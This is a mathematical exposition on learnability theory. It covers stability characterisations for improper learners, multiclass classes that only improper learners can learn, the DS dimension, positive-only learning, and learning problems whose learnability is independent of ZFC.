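Vapnik's trivial problems also have a hypothesis that beats all others on every instance, but in those problems it belongs to H. If we add g to H, both F* and the lowest empirical risk fall to 0 and the converse lemma holds again, but the learner must then compete with g as well as the finite sets.

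### A one-sided version for improper learners

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not state a version of their theorem for improper learners, but their arguments yield one after small changes. Let a rule return elements of a set H′ that contains H, with all losses still between −B and B. The rule competes with H if, for every distribution,

E[ F(A(S)) − F* ] ≤ ε_cons(m),

where F* is still the lowest risk in H. Call it a one-sided near-minimiser if, for every distribution,

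E[ F_S(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} F_S(h) ] ≤ ε_erm(m).

Both differences may be negative. For a proper rule, the second condition defines an AERM. The one-sided theorem is that some rule competes with H if and only if some rule is a one-sided near-minimiser with uniform replace-one stability.

**A stable one-sided near-minimiser competes with H.** Its expected excess risk is at most ε_erm(m) + ε_stable(m), the same bound as for a stable AERM. The same proof applies because the swap identity holds for any output, and the last step, from the lowest empirical risk to F*, involves only members of H.

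**If some rule competes with H, there is a stable one-sided near-minimiser.** Let A compete with H at rate ε_cons, and let A′ run A on the first k = m^(1/3) examples. (For simplicity, let k be a whole number.)

1. *A′ is stable.* As in the 2010 proof, only the k examples that A receives matter, so the stability rate is at most 2Bk/m.
2. *A does well on a resample.* Fix S and draw a sample S′ of k examples from it with replacement, as in the proof of the converse lemma. Since A also competes with H under the uniform distribution on S, the expected excess empirical risk of A(S′) is at most ε_cons(k).
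3. *Repeated positions are rare.* Two given draws coincide with probability 1/m, and there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so some position repeats with probability at most k²/(2m). Excluding this case changes the expected empirical risk by at most 2B times its probability, or Bk²/m.
4. *The first k examples do equally well.* Without repeats, S′ consists of k different examples in random order, and on average over S the first k do just as well.

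Substituting k = m^(1/3) gives

E[ F_S(A′(S)) − inf_{h∈H} F_S(h) ] ≤ ε_cons(m^(1/3)) + B·m^(−1/3),

which completes the proof. For a million examples, B = 1 and a learner with rate 1/√k, A′ uses 100 examples. Its stability rate is 0.0002 and its excess empirical risk is at most 0.11.

With √m examples, as in the 2010 paper, the bound on the probability of a repeat would be 1/2 for every m. This is enough for a proper learner. Its excess empirical risk is never negative, so excluding samples with repeats can at most double the bound on that risk. An improper learner's excess empirical risk can be negative, so very good results on samples with repeats might offset poor results on samples without them.

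A randomised rule can run A on √m examples drawn from the sample with replacement, keeping any repeats. Its expected excess empirical risk is then at most ε_cons(√m) on every sample. Any given example is drawn with probability at most 1/√m, so the rule has strongly uniform stability with rate 2B/√m. The universal learning rule also carries over if one searches among rules that return distributions over H′.

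Requiring an improper rule to fit the sample well may not restrict it. In classification, a rule that can return any function can achieve the lowest possible empirical risk by memorising the most frequent label of each training object. But memorising is unstable, because adding a new object to the sample can reduce the loss on that object from 1 to 0.

### What is lost without properness

On a problem that a proper rule can learn, any two of three properties imply the third: being an AERM, generalising and being consistent. For improper learning only one of these implications remains, namely that a one-sided near-minimiser that generalises also competes with H. The finite-subsets problem with the outside hypothesis g refutes the other two under a continuous distribution:

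- The rule that returns the sample itself has the lowest empirical risk, 1, and its true risk is 2, which equals F*. It is an AERM and consistent, but it does not generalise.
- The rule that always returns the empty set has empirical and true risk 2. It generalises and is consistent, but its empirical risk is 1 above the minimum.

The certificate of non-learnability fails for the same reason. If a rule has exactly two of the three properties, then no proper rule learns the problem, but an improper rule may still learn it, as one does here.

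A weaker form of the converse lemma survives and leads to another certificate. Let F° be the limit of the expected lowest empirical risk over H as the sample grows. This limit never exceeds F*. Now keep k fixed in the proof above and let m grow. The term for repeats vanishes, and nearly the whole sample is fresh for the output of A, so its expected empirical risk approaches its expected true risk. If S_k is a sample of k examples, then

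E[ F(A(S_k)) ] ≤ F° + ε_cons(k).

A rule that competes with H under every distribution must therefore have risk close to F° or lower, and F° can be much lower than F*. In the example with g, F° is 1 and F* is 2. A proper learner's risk cannot be below F*, so the inequality implies F° = F*, which is the converse lemma in the limit.

To prove that no improper learner exists, it is therefore enough to find one distribution under which every permitted output has risk above F° by a constant. Take binary classification with the class of functions that are 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere. Let the objects be uniform on [0, 1] and the labels fair coin flips. For every sample, some member of the class fits it perfectly, so F° = 0, but every classifier, inside or outside the class, has risk 1/2. The class's infinite VC dimension also rules out a learner here, but finding such a distribution also works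 for problems where no such dimension is known.

### Realisable problems

Both versions of the theorem require a single rate that holds for all distributions, including those under which every hypothesis in H does badly. Many results on improper learning, including most of those by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, concern only the realisable case. When losses are non-negative, the difficulty does not arise in this case, because F* is 0 and no output can have a lower risk.

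The one-sided proof also works in the realisable case. If some h in H has zero risk under D, it has zero empirical risk on the sample with probability 1, so the uniform distribution on the sample is realisable too. A realisable problem is therefore learnable, properly or improperly, exactly when some stable rule of the same kind has empirical risk tending to zero at a uniform rate over all realisable distributions. The 2010 certificate is of no use here because F* and the lowest empirical risk are both 0 whether or not the problem is learnable, so any two of the three properties always imply the third.

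A rule that learns the realisable case may not learn the general case. In the finite-subsets problem with losses 1 and 2, no distribution is realisable, so every rule trivially learns the realisable version, but no proper rule learns the full problem. Brukhim and colleagues prove that multiclass classification has no such gap. For any class H that is learnable in the realisable case, they construct an improper learner whose error under every distribution exceeds the lowest error in H by at most order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Running this learner on m^(1/3) examples gives a stable one-sided near-minimiser, even for classes that no proper rule can learn.

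## Classes that only improper learners can learn

In binary classification, every ERM learns any learnable class. With infinitely many labels, some ERMs can fail on a class that others learn, and some learnable classes can be learned only by improper learners. Both occur in realisable problems with the ordinary 0–1 loss.

### Two ERMs for the same class

Daniely and colleagues start with a set X of objects. Each subset A of X has its own label, also written A, and there is one more label, *. The hypothesis h_A gives the label A to every object in A and * to all others. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz call the class of these hypotheses the first Cantor class, because it resembles the construction in Georg Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than elements.

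A learner can identify the hypothesis from a single example with any label other than *. From an example labelled *, it learns only that one object is not in A.

Suppose X has 1,000 equally likely objects and the true hypothesis is h_∅, which labels every object *. After 100 examples, h_∅ fits the sample, but so does h_U, where U is the set of unseen objects. An ERM may return either. If it returns h_U, its empirical risk is 0, but it errs on every unseen object, so its true risk is at least 0.9. By the swap identity, such an ERM isn't stable even on average.

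An ERM that returns h_∅ whenever it has seen only * learns the whole class. If the true hypothesis is h_A, this ERM errs only on objects in A, and only if the sample contains none of them. When A has probability at least ε, a sample of m examples contains nothing from A with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that is 93 examples, however large X is. The ERM that returns h_U needs about 3,000 examples to reach the same accuracy on 1,000 equally likely objects. If X is infinite, and A ranges over the finite sets and their complements, only the first ERM learns the class.

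Daniely and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of hypotheses each ERM might return. For any true hypothesis h_A, the good ERM returns only h_∅ or h_A. When the true hypothesis is h_∅, the bad ERM may return a different hypothesis for every sample.

They also show that the number of examples the worst ERM needs for any class depends on the class's graph dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of objects that can be given a reference labelling such that, for each subset T, some hypothesis agrees with the reference on T and disagrees with it on every other object in the set. In the first Cantor class, the reference that labels everything * meets this condition on all of X, because the complement of T is one of the sets A, so d is the size of X. In the realisable case, the worst ERM needs about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

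Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz embed this contrived-looking class in a common type of linear classifier, which scores each label by an inner product and picks the label with the highest score. The embedding needs only three dimensions, with the subset labels assigned directions spread around a circle and * assigned a direction perpendicular to it. So for some linear classes with d features and k labels, the worst ERM needs order d·log k/ε examples. They also give an efficient algorithm that needs only order d·log(1/ε)/ε examples, whatever k is. That algorithm returns a linear classifier that fits the whole sample, so it is itself an ERM. These classes therefore require a careful choice of ERM but not an improper learner.

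### Sets of half size

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz make every proper learner fail by removing the good hypothesis, h_∅, which is the constant *. Let X have d objects, with d even, and keep only the hypotheses h_A for which A contains exactly d/2 objects.

An improper learner for the smaller class can return a hypothesis that belongs only to the full Cantor class. It can therefore use the good ERM for the full class, which needs log(1/δ)/ε examples whichever hypothesis in the smaller class is true. A proper learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

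To see why, take d = 1,000, choose the true set A at random among the sets of 500 objects, and let the examples be uniform over the 500 objects outside A. Every label is then *. After 100 examples, the learner knows at most 100 objects that are not in A, and at least 900 objects remain possible. It has to return some h_B with 500 objects in B, and h_B errs on every object of B that lies outside A. Even if B avoids all the objects in the sample, about 222 of its 500 objects lie outside A on average. The expected risk is therefore at least 222/500, or 0.44, while the constant * has risk 0. (For the factor 1/ε, the proof puts most of the probability on one uninformative object, so that only about one example in 1/(16ε) says anything about A.)

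A proper learner can learn from the examples where not to put its 500 objects, but it still has to put them somewhere. An improper learner has to identify A only if A matters for the risk, and in that case A's label soon appears in the sample.

A second distribution connects this class with the converse lemma. Let the examples be uniform over all d objects and always labelled *:

- Every hypothesis in the class errs on exactly half of the objects, so F* is 1/2.
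- If the sample has at most d/2 examples, some set A of half size avoids all of them, and h_A has empirical risk 0.
- The constant *, outside the class, has risk 0. A rule that always returned it would be perfectly stable and would fit this sample as well as any member of the class, which is what the one-sided stability condition asks for.

If a proper rule learned the problem, the lowest empirical risk would approach F* at one rate for all distributions. For this distribution, the two differ by 1/2 at every sample size up to d/2. The distribution is not realisable, so it rules out proper learning only in the agnostic case. The realisable case requires the argument with a random A.

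A single class without any proper learner has to combine all values of d. The appendix of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz takes a separate block of d objects for each even d. Each hypothesis chooses half of one block and labels everything outside that block *. But this class still has a proper learner in the realisable case. If the sample contains only the label *, the learner can return a hypothesis whose set lies in a block that hardly any examples came from. Among many blocks, at least one has a small probability, and a hypothesis whose set lies in that block is almost as good as the constant *.

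To repair the construction, we define each hypothesis by a choice of half of every block, and use a label that encodes the whole choice. To keep the number of labels countable, each hypothesis can use a default half in all but finitely many blocks. A proper learner then errs in whichever block the distribution uses, so the lower bound holds for every d and no proper learner can learn the class. A single label other than * still identifies the true hypothesis, so the improper learner needs no more examples than before.

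### The one-inclusion algorithm

The improper learner above depends on the special role of *. For a general class, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use the one-inclusion algorithm, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised for binary classification in 1988 and others extended to many labels in 2006. It predicts the label of one test object at a time, given m − 1 labelled training objects:

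1. List all the ways in which hypotheses in H label the m objects, including the test object.
2. For each of the m objects, group together the labellings that agree on all the other objects. These groups are the edges of a hypergraph whose vertices are the labellings.
3. Choose one winner in each group. Make the choices so that the largest number of groups lost by any one labelling is as small as possible.
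4. The training labels leave only one possible group for the test object. Predict the label that the winner of this group gives it.

The training and test objects are independent draws from the same distribution, so the test object is equally likely to be any of the m. The algorithm errs only if the true labelling loses the group for that object. If the true labelling loses r groups, the probability of an error is r/m.

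In the earlier example with sets of half size, if the m objects are different and m is at most d/2, one possible labelling gives * to all of them. For each object, this all-* labelling shares a group with the labellings that give a set's label to that object alone. Every other group contains only one labelling. If the all-* labelling wins all m of its groups, every other labelling loses at most one, and the error probability is at most 1/m. If it lost them all, the algorithm would always err when the true labelling is all-*. The minimisation in the third step therefore makes the algorithm predict * in all m of these groups, except possibly one, even though the constant * is not in the class.

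Predictions for different test objects may come from different hypotheses, so the classifier need not belong to H. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the algorithm is nearly optimal for every class. The degree of a labelling is the number of its groups that contain at least one other labelling. Let μ(m) be the highest average degree in any finite part of the hypergraph, for the worst choice of m objects. The algorithm's error is at most μ(m)/m. No algorithm can guarantee an error below half of that, because if the truth is a random labelling from the densest part, the learner often has to guess between equally likely labels. A version of the algorithm that uses repeated runs and a test set needs at most log(1/δ)·log(1/ε) times as many examples as the best possible learner, up to constants.

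The algorithm has to consider all labellings of the sample for each new prediction, and Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz describe a direct implementation as prohibitively inefficient.

### The DS dimension

The sequence μ(m) determines the sample size, but a single number is easier to work with. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proposed one, now called the DS dimension. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner define it through pseudo-cubes in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025). A pseudo-cube is a finite, non-empty set of labellings of d objects. For each labelling in the set and each object, the set must contain another labelling that differs only on that object. The DS dimension of H is the largest d for which H's labellings of some d objects contain a pseudo-cube.

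With two labels, a partner has to flip the label of one object, so a pseudo-cube contains all 2^d labellings and the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. With more labels, it can look different. Suppose the first of two objects can have the labels a, b and c, and the second 1, 2 and 3. The six labellings

a1, a2, b2, b3, c3, c1

form a pseudo-cube. For example, a1 has the partner a2, which changes the second label, and the partner c1, which changes the first. But no two labels of the first object combine with two labels of the second in all four ways. The older Natarajan dimension requires such a full cube, so it is 1 for this class, while the DS dimension is 2.

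A pseudo-cube makes learning hard because the labels of any d − 1 objects never determine the label of the remaining one. If the truth is a random member of the pseudo-cube, a learner that knows all the other labels still errs on the remaining object with probability at least 1/2. This argument requires a finite set. An infinite set of labellings can have all the required partners and form a tree, with an edge between any two partners. If the learner always chooses the partner closer to a fixed root, it errs on at most one of the d objects for each true labelling, so its error is at most 1/d.

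Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that every learnable class has finite DS dimension. They conjectured that μ(m) is at most a constant times this dimension when m is at least the dimension, which would make the sample size needed for learning proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that finite DS dimension is also sufficient for learnability with any number of labels, so a class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite.

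The repaired class without a proper learner has DS dimension 1 because it has no pseudo-cube on two objects. A labelling in such a pseudo-cube that gave one object a label other than * would need a partner with the same label there and a different label on the other object. No such partner exists, because each label other than * belongs to only one hypothesis. That leaves only the labelling that is * on both objects, which has no partner either. The graph dimension of the class is infinite, and this gap between the two dimensions requires infinitely many labels. Daniely and colleagues cite a bound by which, with k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension, which is never larger than the DS dimension. With finitely many labels, every ERM therefore learns every learnable class, although a proper learner may need many more examples than an improper one.

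### Regularisation that depends on the test object

The one-inclusion algorithm works very differently from minimising a penalised risk. Julian Asilis and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a simpler rule could replace it. Ordinary regularisation gives each hypothesis a fixed penalty and returns one hypothesis, so it is proper and can't learn the repaired class. Their proposal, local regularisation, uses a penalty ψ(h, x) that can also depend on the test object x. For each x, the learner picks a hypothesis with the lowest penalty at x among those that fit the sample, and predicts the label that hypothesis gives x.

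This is enough for the sets of half size. Let the penalty of h_A at x be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. Suppose every label in the sample is *. For any x outside the true set, the true hypothesis fits the sample and has penalty 0, so the learner predicts *. It can therefore err only on the true set, which is unlikely to have a large probability if no sample point fell in it. The predictions for different objects come from different hypotheses, as with the one-inclusion algorithm, but the learner needs no hypergraph.

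Asilis and colleagues asked whether every learnable multiclass problem has a penalty of this kind. Hou (2026) proved that some do not, in *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*. In 2025, Sky Jafar, Asilis and Shaddin Dughmi had shown the same for the setting in which the learner predicts a single withheld label. Hou points out that their argument forces an error at one object, which may have a negligible probability in ordinary learning.

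Hou's instances are tournaments on q players, in which every pair of players has played a match. Each hypothesis corresponds to one pair and labels a tournament with the winner of that pair's match. There is a separate block of hypotheses and tournaments for each q. The class is easy to learn, since about log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. The learner predicts the only name it has seen until both players' names have appeared as labels, and then it can identify the pair. The DS dimension of the class is at most 2.

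For the lower bound, suppose the true pair contains player v, and tournaments are drawn at random from those in which v wins the pair's match. Every label is then v. Another pair containing v also fits the sample if v won that pair's match in every sampled tournament, which has probability 2^(−n) for n examples. With 1,025 players and ten examples, about one other pair fits on average. The learner predicts the wrong name on a new tournament if v loses the other pair's match there and that pair has a lower penalty than the true pair on that tournament.

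To avoid this, the penalties on each tournament would have to rank every player's wins before that player's losses. But if u beats w, w beats v and v beats u, no ranking can do this for all three players:

- for u, the match between u and w has to come before the one between u and v;
- for v, the match between u and v has to come before the one between v and w;
- for w, the match between v and w has to come before the one between u and w.

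A quarter of all triples in a random tournament form a cycle. Hou deduces that for any penalty, with ties broken in a fixed order, some pair and player give an expected risk of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.008, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. Asilis and colleagues also studied penalties that may depend on the unlabelled sample, which Hou's result does not cover.

### Classifiers that an adversary can perturb

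Proper learners can also fail with only two labels if errors are defined more strictly. In adversarially robust classification, each object x has a set of perturbations, such as slightly altered versions of an image. A classifier has robust loss 1 at x if it misclassifies any perturbation of x. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that some of these classes have no proper robust learner.

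The sets of half size give such an example. Take d objects with separate sets of perturbations. For each set A of d/2 objects, let g_A answer 1 everywhere except at one perturbation of each object in A, where it answers 0. Choose these exceptions so that no two classifiers share one. The VC dimension is at most 1, because only one classifier answers 0 at any given exception. If the correct label is always 1, g_A has robust loss 1 on objects in A and 0 on the others, the same as h_A when all labels are *. A proper learner therefore needs order d examples, while the constant classifier 1, which is outside the class, has robust loss 0. Combining blocks of every size, as before, gives a class that no proper learner can learn.

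### Learning from positive examples only

In the multiclass and robust examples, it takes an infinite class to make every proper learner fail. If the learner sees only positive examples, a class with two members is enough. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this form of binary classification in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. A concept is the set of objects with label 1. The learner receives random objects from the true concept, but its error is measured over the full distribution, including objects outside the concept. Since the sample and the risk are based on different distributions, this problem lies outside the General Learning Setting, and the 2010 theorem does not apply.

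Improper learners can use the closure rule, which returns the intersection of all concepts that contain the sample. The true concept is one of these, so the closure has no false positives. By an older theorem, improper learning is possible exactly when the class of all finite intersections of concepts has finite VC dimension.

The closure may not be in the class. Suppose the class consists of {0, 1} and {0, 2}, and every positive example is 0. The closure is {0}, but a proper learner has to return one of the two concepts, and both fit the sample equally well. If it returns {0, 1} when the true concept is {0, 2}, and the distribution puts half of its probability on 0 and half on 1, its error is 1/2. The same holds with 1 and 2 swapped, so for at least one of the two concepts there is a distribution under which the learner has error 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however large the sample.

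A larger class can be easier to learn. One example is the class of all pairs {1, a} with a = 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the sample consists only of 1s, a learner can draw a at random from N values. Whatever the distribution, the added number has an expected probability of at most 1/N. With N = 128, which takes seven random bits, the expected false-positive error is below 0.008. The error from missing the true second number is also small, because that number would probably have appeared in the sample if it were common.

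Ben-David and colleagues formalise this idea as a condition they call uniform exterior separability. For every η > 0 there must be a number M, the same for all samples, such that each sample has a list of M concepts that all contain it, and no object outside the sample's closure belongs to more than a fraction η of the list. They prove that a class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

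A random choice from the list is then a proper learner. The condition limits its false positives, and finite VC dimension limits the positives it misses. The proof that the condition is necessary starts with any finite set S that some concept contains and runs a proper learner on random examples from S. For any object x outside the closure of S, some concept contains S but not x. The distribution may put half of its probability on x without changing the positive examples, so a successful learner can include x only rarely. This must hold for every such x at once, so the learner's output is a random concept that rarely contains any particular object outside the closure. Because the VC dimension is finite, a list of bounded length can replace this random concept.

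Only randomised proper learners can learn the class of pairs {1, a}. Given n copies of 1, a deterministic proper learner returns a fixed pair {1, a}. If the true pair is different and half of the probability is on a, the learner sees this sample every time and always has error 1/2. In ordinary binary classification, by contrast, randomised and deterministic proper learners can learn the same classes.

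Some classes have a deterministic proper learner but no deterministic ERM that learns. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the class contains the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i ≥ 3. Samples with only 1s and 2s are difficult because their closure, {1, 2}, is not in the class. For these samples, the learner can use the number k of 1s as its source of randomness and return {1, 2, k}. With 10,000 examples, half of them 1s on average, the most likely value of k has a probability of only 0.008, so {1, 2, k} rarely includes a common wrong number.

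This fails if 1 is rare, since k is then predictable. The learner therefore returns {2} if at most √n of the n examples are 1s, misclassifying those examples, and returns {1} if 2 is equally rare. An ERM cannot do this. Suppose 1 has probability 1/n among the positives. The sample contains exactly one 1 with probability at least 0.37, and a deterministic ERM then has to return {1, 2, a} for some fixed a. If a is not in the true concept and has half the total probability, the error is 1/2. The successful learner misclassifies at most √n of the n training examples, and this fraction tends to zero, so it is still an asymptotic ERM.

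The same class is a counterexample to Balas Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that proper learning from positive examples requires the closure of every sample to be in the class. Ben-David and colleagues show that this requirement does hold for learners that keep returning the same concept when further examples all lie in it. This kind of stability is different from replace-one stability. The learner that returns {1, 2, k} is not stable in this sense, because another 1 in the sample changes k.

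## Whether a combinatorial dimension can replace the stability condition

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped to replace the stability condition with a combinatorial one, such as finite VC dimension. Three objects and eight hypotheses that label them in every possible way are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 3, but showing that a problem has no stable AERM requires ruling out every function from samples to hypotheses.

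Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues made this difference precise in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (2017). A dimension assigns each class a whole number or infinity. It has finite character if, whenever the dimension is at least some whole number d, finitely many points and hypotheses are enough to show this. The VC, Natarajan, graph and Littlestone dimensions all have this property, and so does the DS dimension, because a pseudo-cube is finite. Their formal definition is broader. It requires only that "the dimension is at least d" be equivalent to a formula whose quantifiers range over points and hypotheses, so the formula can't refer to learning rules. They found a learning problem for which no dimension of finite character determines what is learnable.

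### Estimating the maximum

In the problem of estimating the maximum (EMX), a hypothesis is a subset of a domain X, and the learner has to return a member of the class H whose probability is close to the highest in H. In the General Learning Setting, the loss of h on z is 0 if z lies in h and 1 otherwise. The learner must be proper, since an improper one could always return X itself.

The difficult class consists of all finite subsets of [0, 1]. The 2010 certificate rules out a learner for this class in the earlier finite-subsets problem, but EMX allows fewer distributions. All the probability must lie on a countable set of points, so that any subset of X a rule returns has a well-defined probability. Allowing only finitely many points leads to the same results. The certificate needs a continuous distribution, under which F* is 1 while the lowest empirical risk is 0. If the support is countable,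 finite sets can have probability arbitrarily close to 1. F* is then 0, the same as the lowest empirical risk, so the certificate no longer rules out a learner.

The earlier direct argument, which takes D to be uniform on N random points, needs only distributions with finite support. But it averages over the choice of those points, and that average exists only if the rule is measurable. Roughly, this means that the event "a random point lies in the rule's output on a random sample" has a well-defined probability. So the argument proves only that no measurable rule learns the class. EMX allows any function from samples to finite sets as a rule, measurable or not, and whether one of these functions learns the class depends on how many real numbers there are.

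### Learning as a form of compression

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues translate the problem into a game for two cooperating players, Alice and Bob, who agree on a strategy beforehand. Alice receives a finite subset S of X and sends Bob some of its points. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of S. The question is whether some strategy lets Alice send at most k points, however large S is.

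If X is the set of natural numbers, one point is enough. Alice sends the largest number in S, and Bob answers with all numbers up to it.

If X is uncountable, it is not enough for Alice to send at most one point. Choose a countably infinite subset C of X. Bob's answers to the empty message and to single points of C together contain only countably many points, so some x in X is in none of them. Give Alice the set {x, c}, where c is in C. She can't send c or nothing, because Bob's answer would omit x. She must send x, and his answer to x must contain c. Since this holds for every c in C, his answer to x would have to contain all of C, which is impossible because his answers are finite.

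Let ℵ₀ be the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ the next larger infinite size, and so on. If X has size ℵ₁, it can be ordered so that each point has only countably many predecessors, and Alice then needs to send only two points. The players number the predecessors of each point in advance. Alice sends the last point x of S and, from the rest of S, the point with the highest number among the predecessors of x. Bob answers with x and all its predecessors up to that number. In general, k + 1 points suffice exactly when X has size at most ℵ_k.

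A strategy with k points gives a learner that, given m examples, returns the union of Bob's answers to all messages of at most k points from the sample. To bound its error, suppose we draw m + 1 points and leave out one at random. For some k of these points, Bob's answer contains all m + 1. Unless the omitted point is one of those k, the learner's output contains it. The expected probability that the output misses a new point is therefore at most k/(m + 1).

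Conversely, a learner gives Alice and Bob a strategy. Suppose that, with probability at least 2/3, the learner finds a set of probability above 2/3 from n examples. Let S have more than 3n/2 points. If running the learner on n points of S never recovered another point of S, then under the uniform distribution on S, its output would contain at most the n points it had seen, which is less than 2/3 of S. So some point can be recovered from n others, and Alice can drop it. She repeats this until at most 3n/2 points remain, and Bob reverses the steps by running the learner repeatedly.

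The finite subsets of [0, 1] are thus learnable exactly when the interval has size ℵ_k for some finite k.

### What independence from the axioms means

The standard axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), don't determine the size of the interval. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, which puts the size of the interval at ℵ₁, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. Under this hypothesis, 199 examples bring the expected missed probability down to 1%. In a model of ZFC where the interval is larger than every ℵ_k with k finite, no number of examples guarantees even a probability of 2/3. The learnability of the finite-subsets class is therefore independent of ZFC, provided that ZFC is consistent, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable.

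Independence alone doesn't rule out a dimension, because the dimension might also differ between models. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues therefore compare two models, one inside the other, that have the same real numbers and the same finite sets of reals. The larger model satisfies the continuum hypothesis, while in the smaller one the reals are larger than every ℵ_k. The sizes can differ because only the larger model contains a function that pairs the reals one-to-one with a set of size ℵ₁. A formula about points and hypotheses has the same truth value in both models, but the class of finite sets is learnable in only one of them. Therefore, no dimension of finite character can characterise EMX learnability, even at one fixed accuracy such as 1/3.

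The stability theorem still holds after this change of model. Its proof applies the learner only to samples from D and to resamples from S, so it still works if all distributions have countable support. The finite-subsets class has a stable AERM in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The stability condition can change with learnability between the models because it refers to functions from samples to hypotheses, which is also why it is hard to check.

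It is unclear how much this example bears on learning in practice. If learning rules must be measurable, the class is unlearnable in every model of set theory, so the example no longer distinguishes between models. The learner that exists under the continuum hypothesis relies on an ordering of the reals that nobody can write down.

Independence from the axioms is different from undecidability in the computational sense, although people often use "undecidable" for both. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, reserves the word for questions that no Turing machine can answer in finite time, such as the halting problem, which no single program answers correctly for all programs. A statement is independent if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The EMX statement is about whether any learning rule exists, including rules that no computer could run.

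### Proper multiclass learning

Later papers proved independence of ZFC for other learning problems by relating them to EMX. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) lists class-ratio learning, bandit learning and proper multiclass learning, and credits the result for the last to *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Julian Asilis and colleagues, 2025).

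A relative of the Cantor class shows how requiring a proper learner can turn classification into an EMX problem. For each finite subset A of [0, 1], let h_A label every point of A with 0 and every other point with "A". If a label other than 0 appears in the sample, the learner knows the true hypothesis. If only 0s appear, a proper learner must return some h_B where B contains most of the probability, which is the EMX problem for finite sets. An EMX learner therefore yields a proper learner for this class in the realisable case, and the converse also holds.

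Under the same conventions about rules and distributions, whether this class is properly learnable is independent of ZFC. Improper learning is as easy as in the Cantor examples, and the DS dimension is again 1. So no dimension of finite character can characterise *proper* multiclass learnability the way the DS dimension characterises improper learnability.

### An obstacle that does not involve set theory

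Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, gave a different kind of negative result. In distribution learning, the learner receives examples from an unknown member of a class of distributions and must return a distribution close to it in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The learner may be improper, meaning that it may return a distribution outside the class.

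The building block is a distribution that puts probability 1 − η on the number 0 and spreads the remaining η evenly over an unknown subset of {1, …, n}. For η = 0.01, a learner that always puts probability 1 on 0 is within 0.01 of the truth without any data. But if n is four million, a learner needs at least a million examples to get within 0.00125, because a smaller sample leaves most of the subset unseen.

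Combining blocks with η tending to zero and n growing gives a learnable class, because at any given accuracy only finitely many distributions matter. For any function of 1/ε, n can be made to grow fast enough that the required sample size outgrows it. A dimension with whole-number values gives only countably many bounds on the sample size, one for each value. Some learnable class exceeds them all, so no such dimension can bound the sample size for distribution learning.

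A weaker requirement is a test that only separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Lechner and Ben-David call such a test finitary if it consists of countably many conditions, a class is unlearnable exactly when it meets all of them, and finitely many members of the class are enough to show that it meets any given condition. For binary classification, the conditions "the class shatters a set of size d", for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, form such a test.

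For distribution learning, no such list exists:

1. For each k, let Q_k contain all the blocks with η = 1/k and n arbitrary. Q_k is unlearnable, so it meets every condition on the list, including the k-th.
2. Choose finitely many members of Q_k that already show this for the k-th condition.
3. The union of these finite sets over all k meets every condition, so it should be unlearnable. But at any accuracy only finitely many of its members matter, so it is learnable.

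These results hold in the realisable case and in an agnostic version where the learner's distance from the target distribution may be up to three times that of the best distribution in the class, plus ε. They are theorems of ZFC about distributions on the natural numbers, where measurability is not an issue.

Distribution learning lies outside the General Learning Setting because total variation distance isn't an average loss over instances. But Lechner and Ben-David prove the same two results for regression, which is part of the setting, using functions that take only the value 0 and a small positive value. These results rule out a single finitary test for the whole General Learning Setting.

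Lechner and Ben-David's impossibility result leaves room for a dimension at every scale, because their constructions all use classes that are learnable down to some accuracy and no further. The fat-shattering dimension, for example, characterises learnability in regression with a separate number for each scale. They point out that this does not contradict their result, since each number concerns learning up to a fixed accuracy. The EMX theorem excludes even scale-dependent dimensions, but only for proper learners and only if arbitrary functions count as learning rules.

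### The marker class

The last section described proper learning from positive examples only, where some classes have a randomised learner but no deterministic one. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra asked which classes a deterministic proper learner can learn when it sees the examples but not their order. Their answer again depends on set theory, but the proof doesn't rely on EMX.

The marker class is defined on an infinite set A and a separate list of markers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. It contains the concept {x} for every point x and the concept h_j = A ∪ {b_j} for every j, and its VC dimension is 2. If the sample contains many different points of A and no marker, a learner that returns {x} misses nearly all the positive examples, so it should return some h_j. But it has no evidence about the markers, and b_j may be a negative example with half of the total probability. A randomised learner draws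 j from a long list, while a deterministic learner must vary j from sample to sample.

This is possible if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. The points of A can then be treated as distinct real numbers, and the learner can use a fixed list of all rational numbers. Given a sample of n examples in which no point appears too often, the learner finds the first rational number on the list with at least n^(2/3)/2 examples on either side. It encodes the position of this cut in the list and the number of examples below it as a single index j, and returns h_j. The learner returns a particular h_j only if the sample has exactly the right number of examples below one particular cut, which has probability at most 2/n^(1/3), or 0.02 for a million examples.

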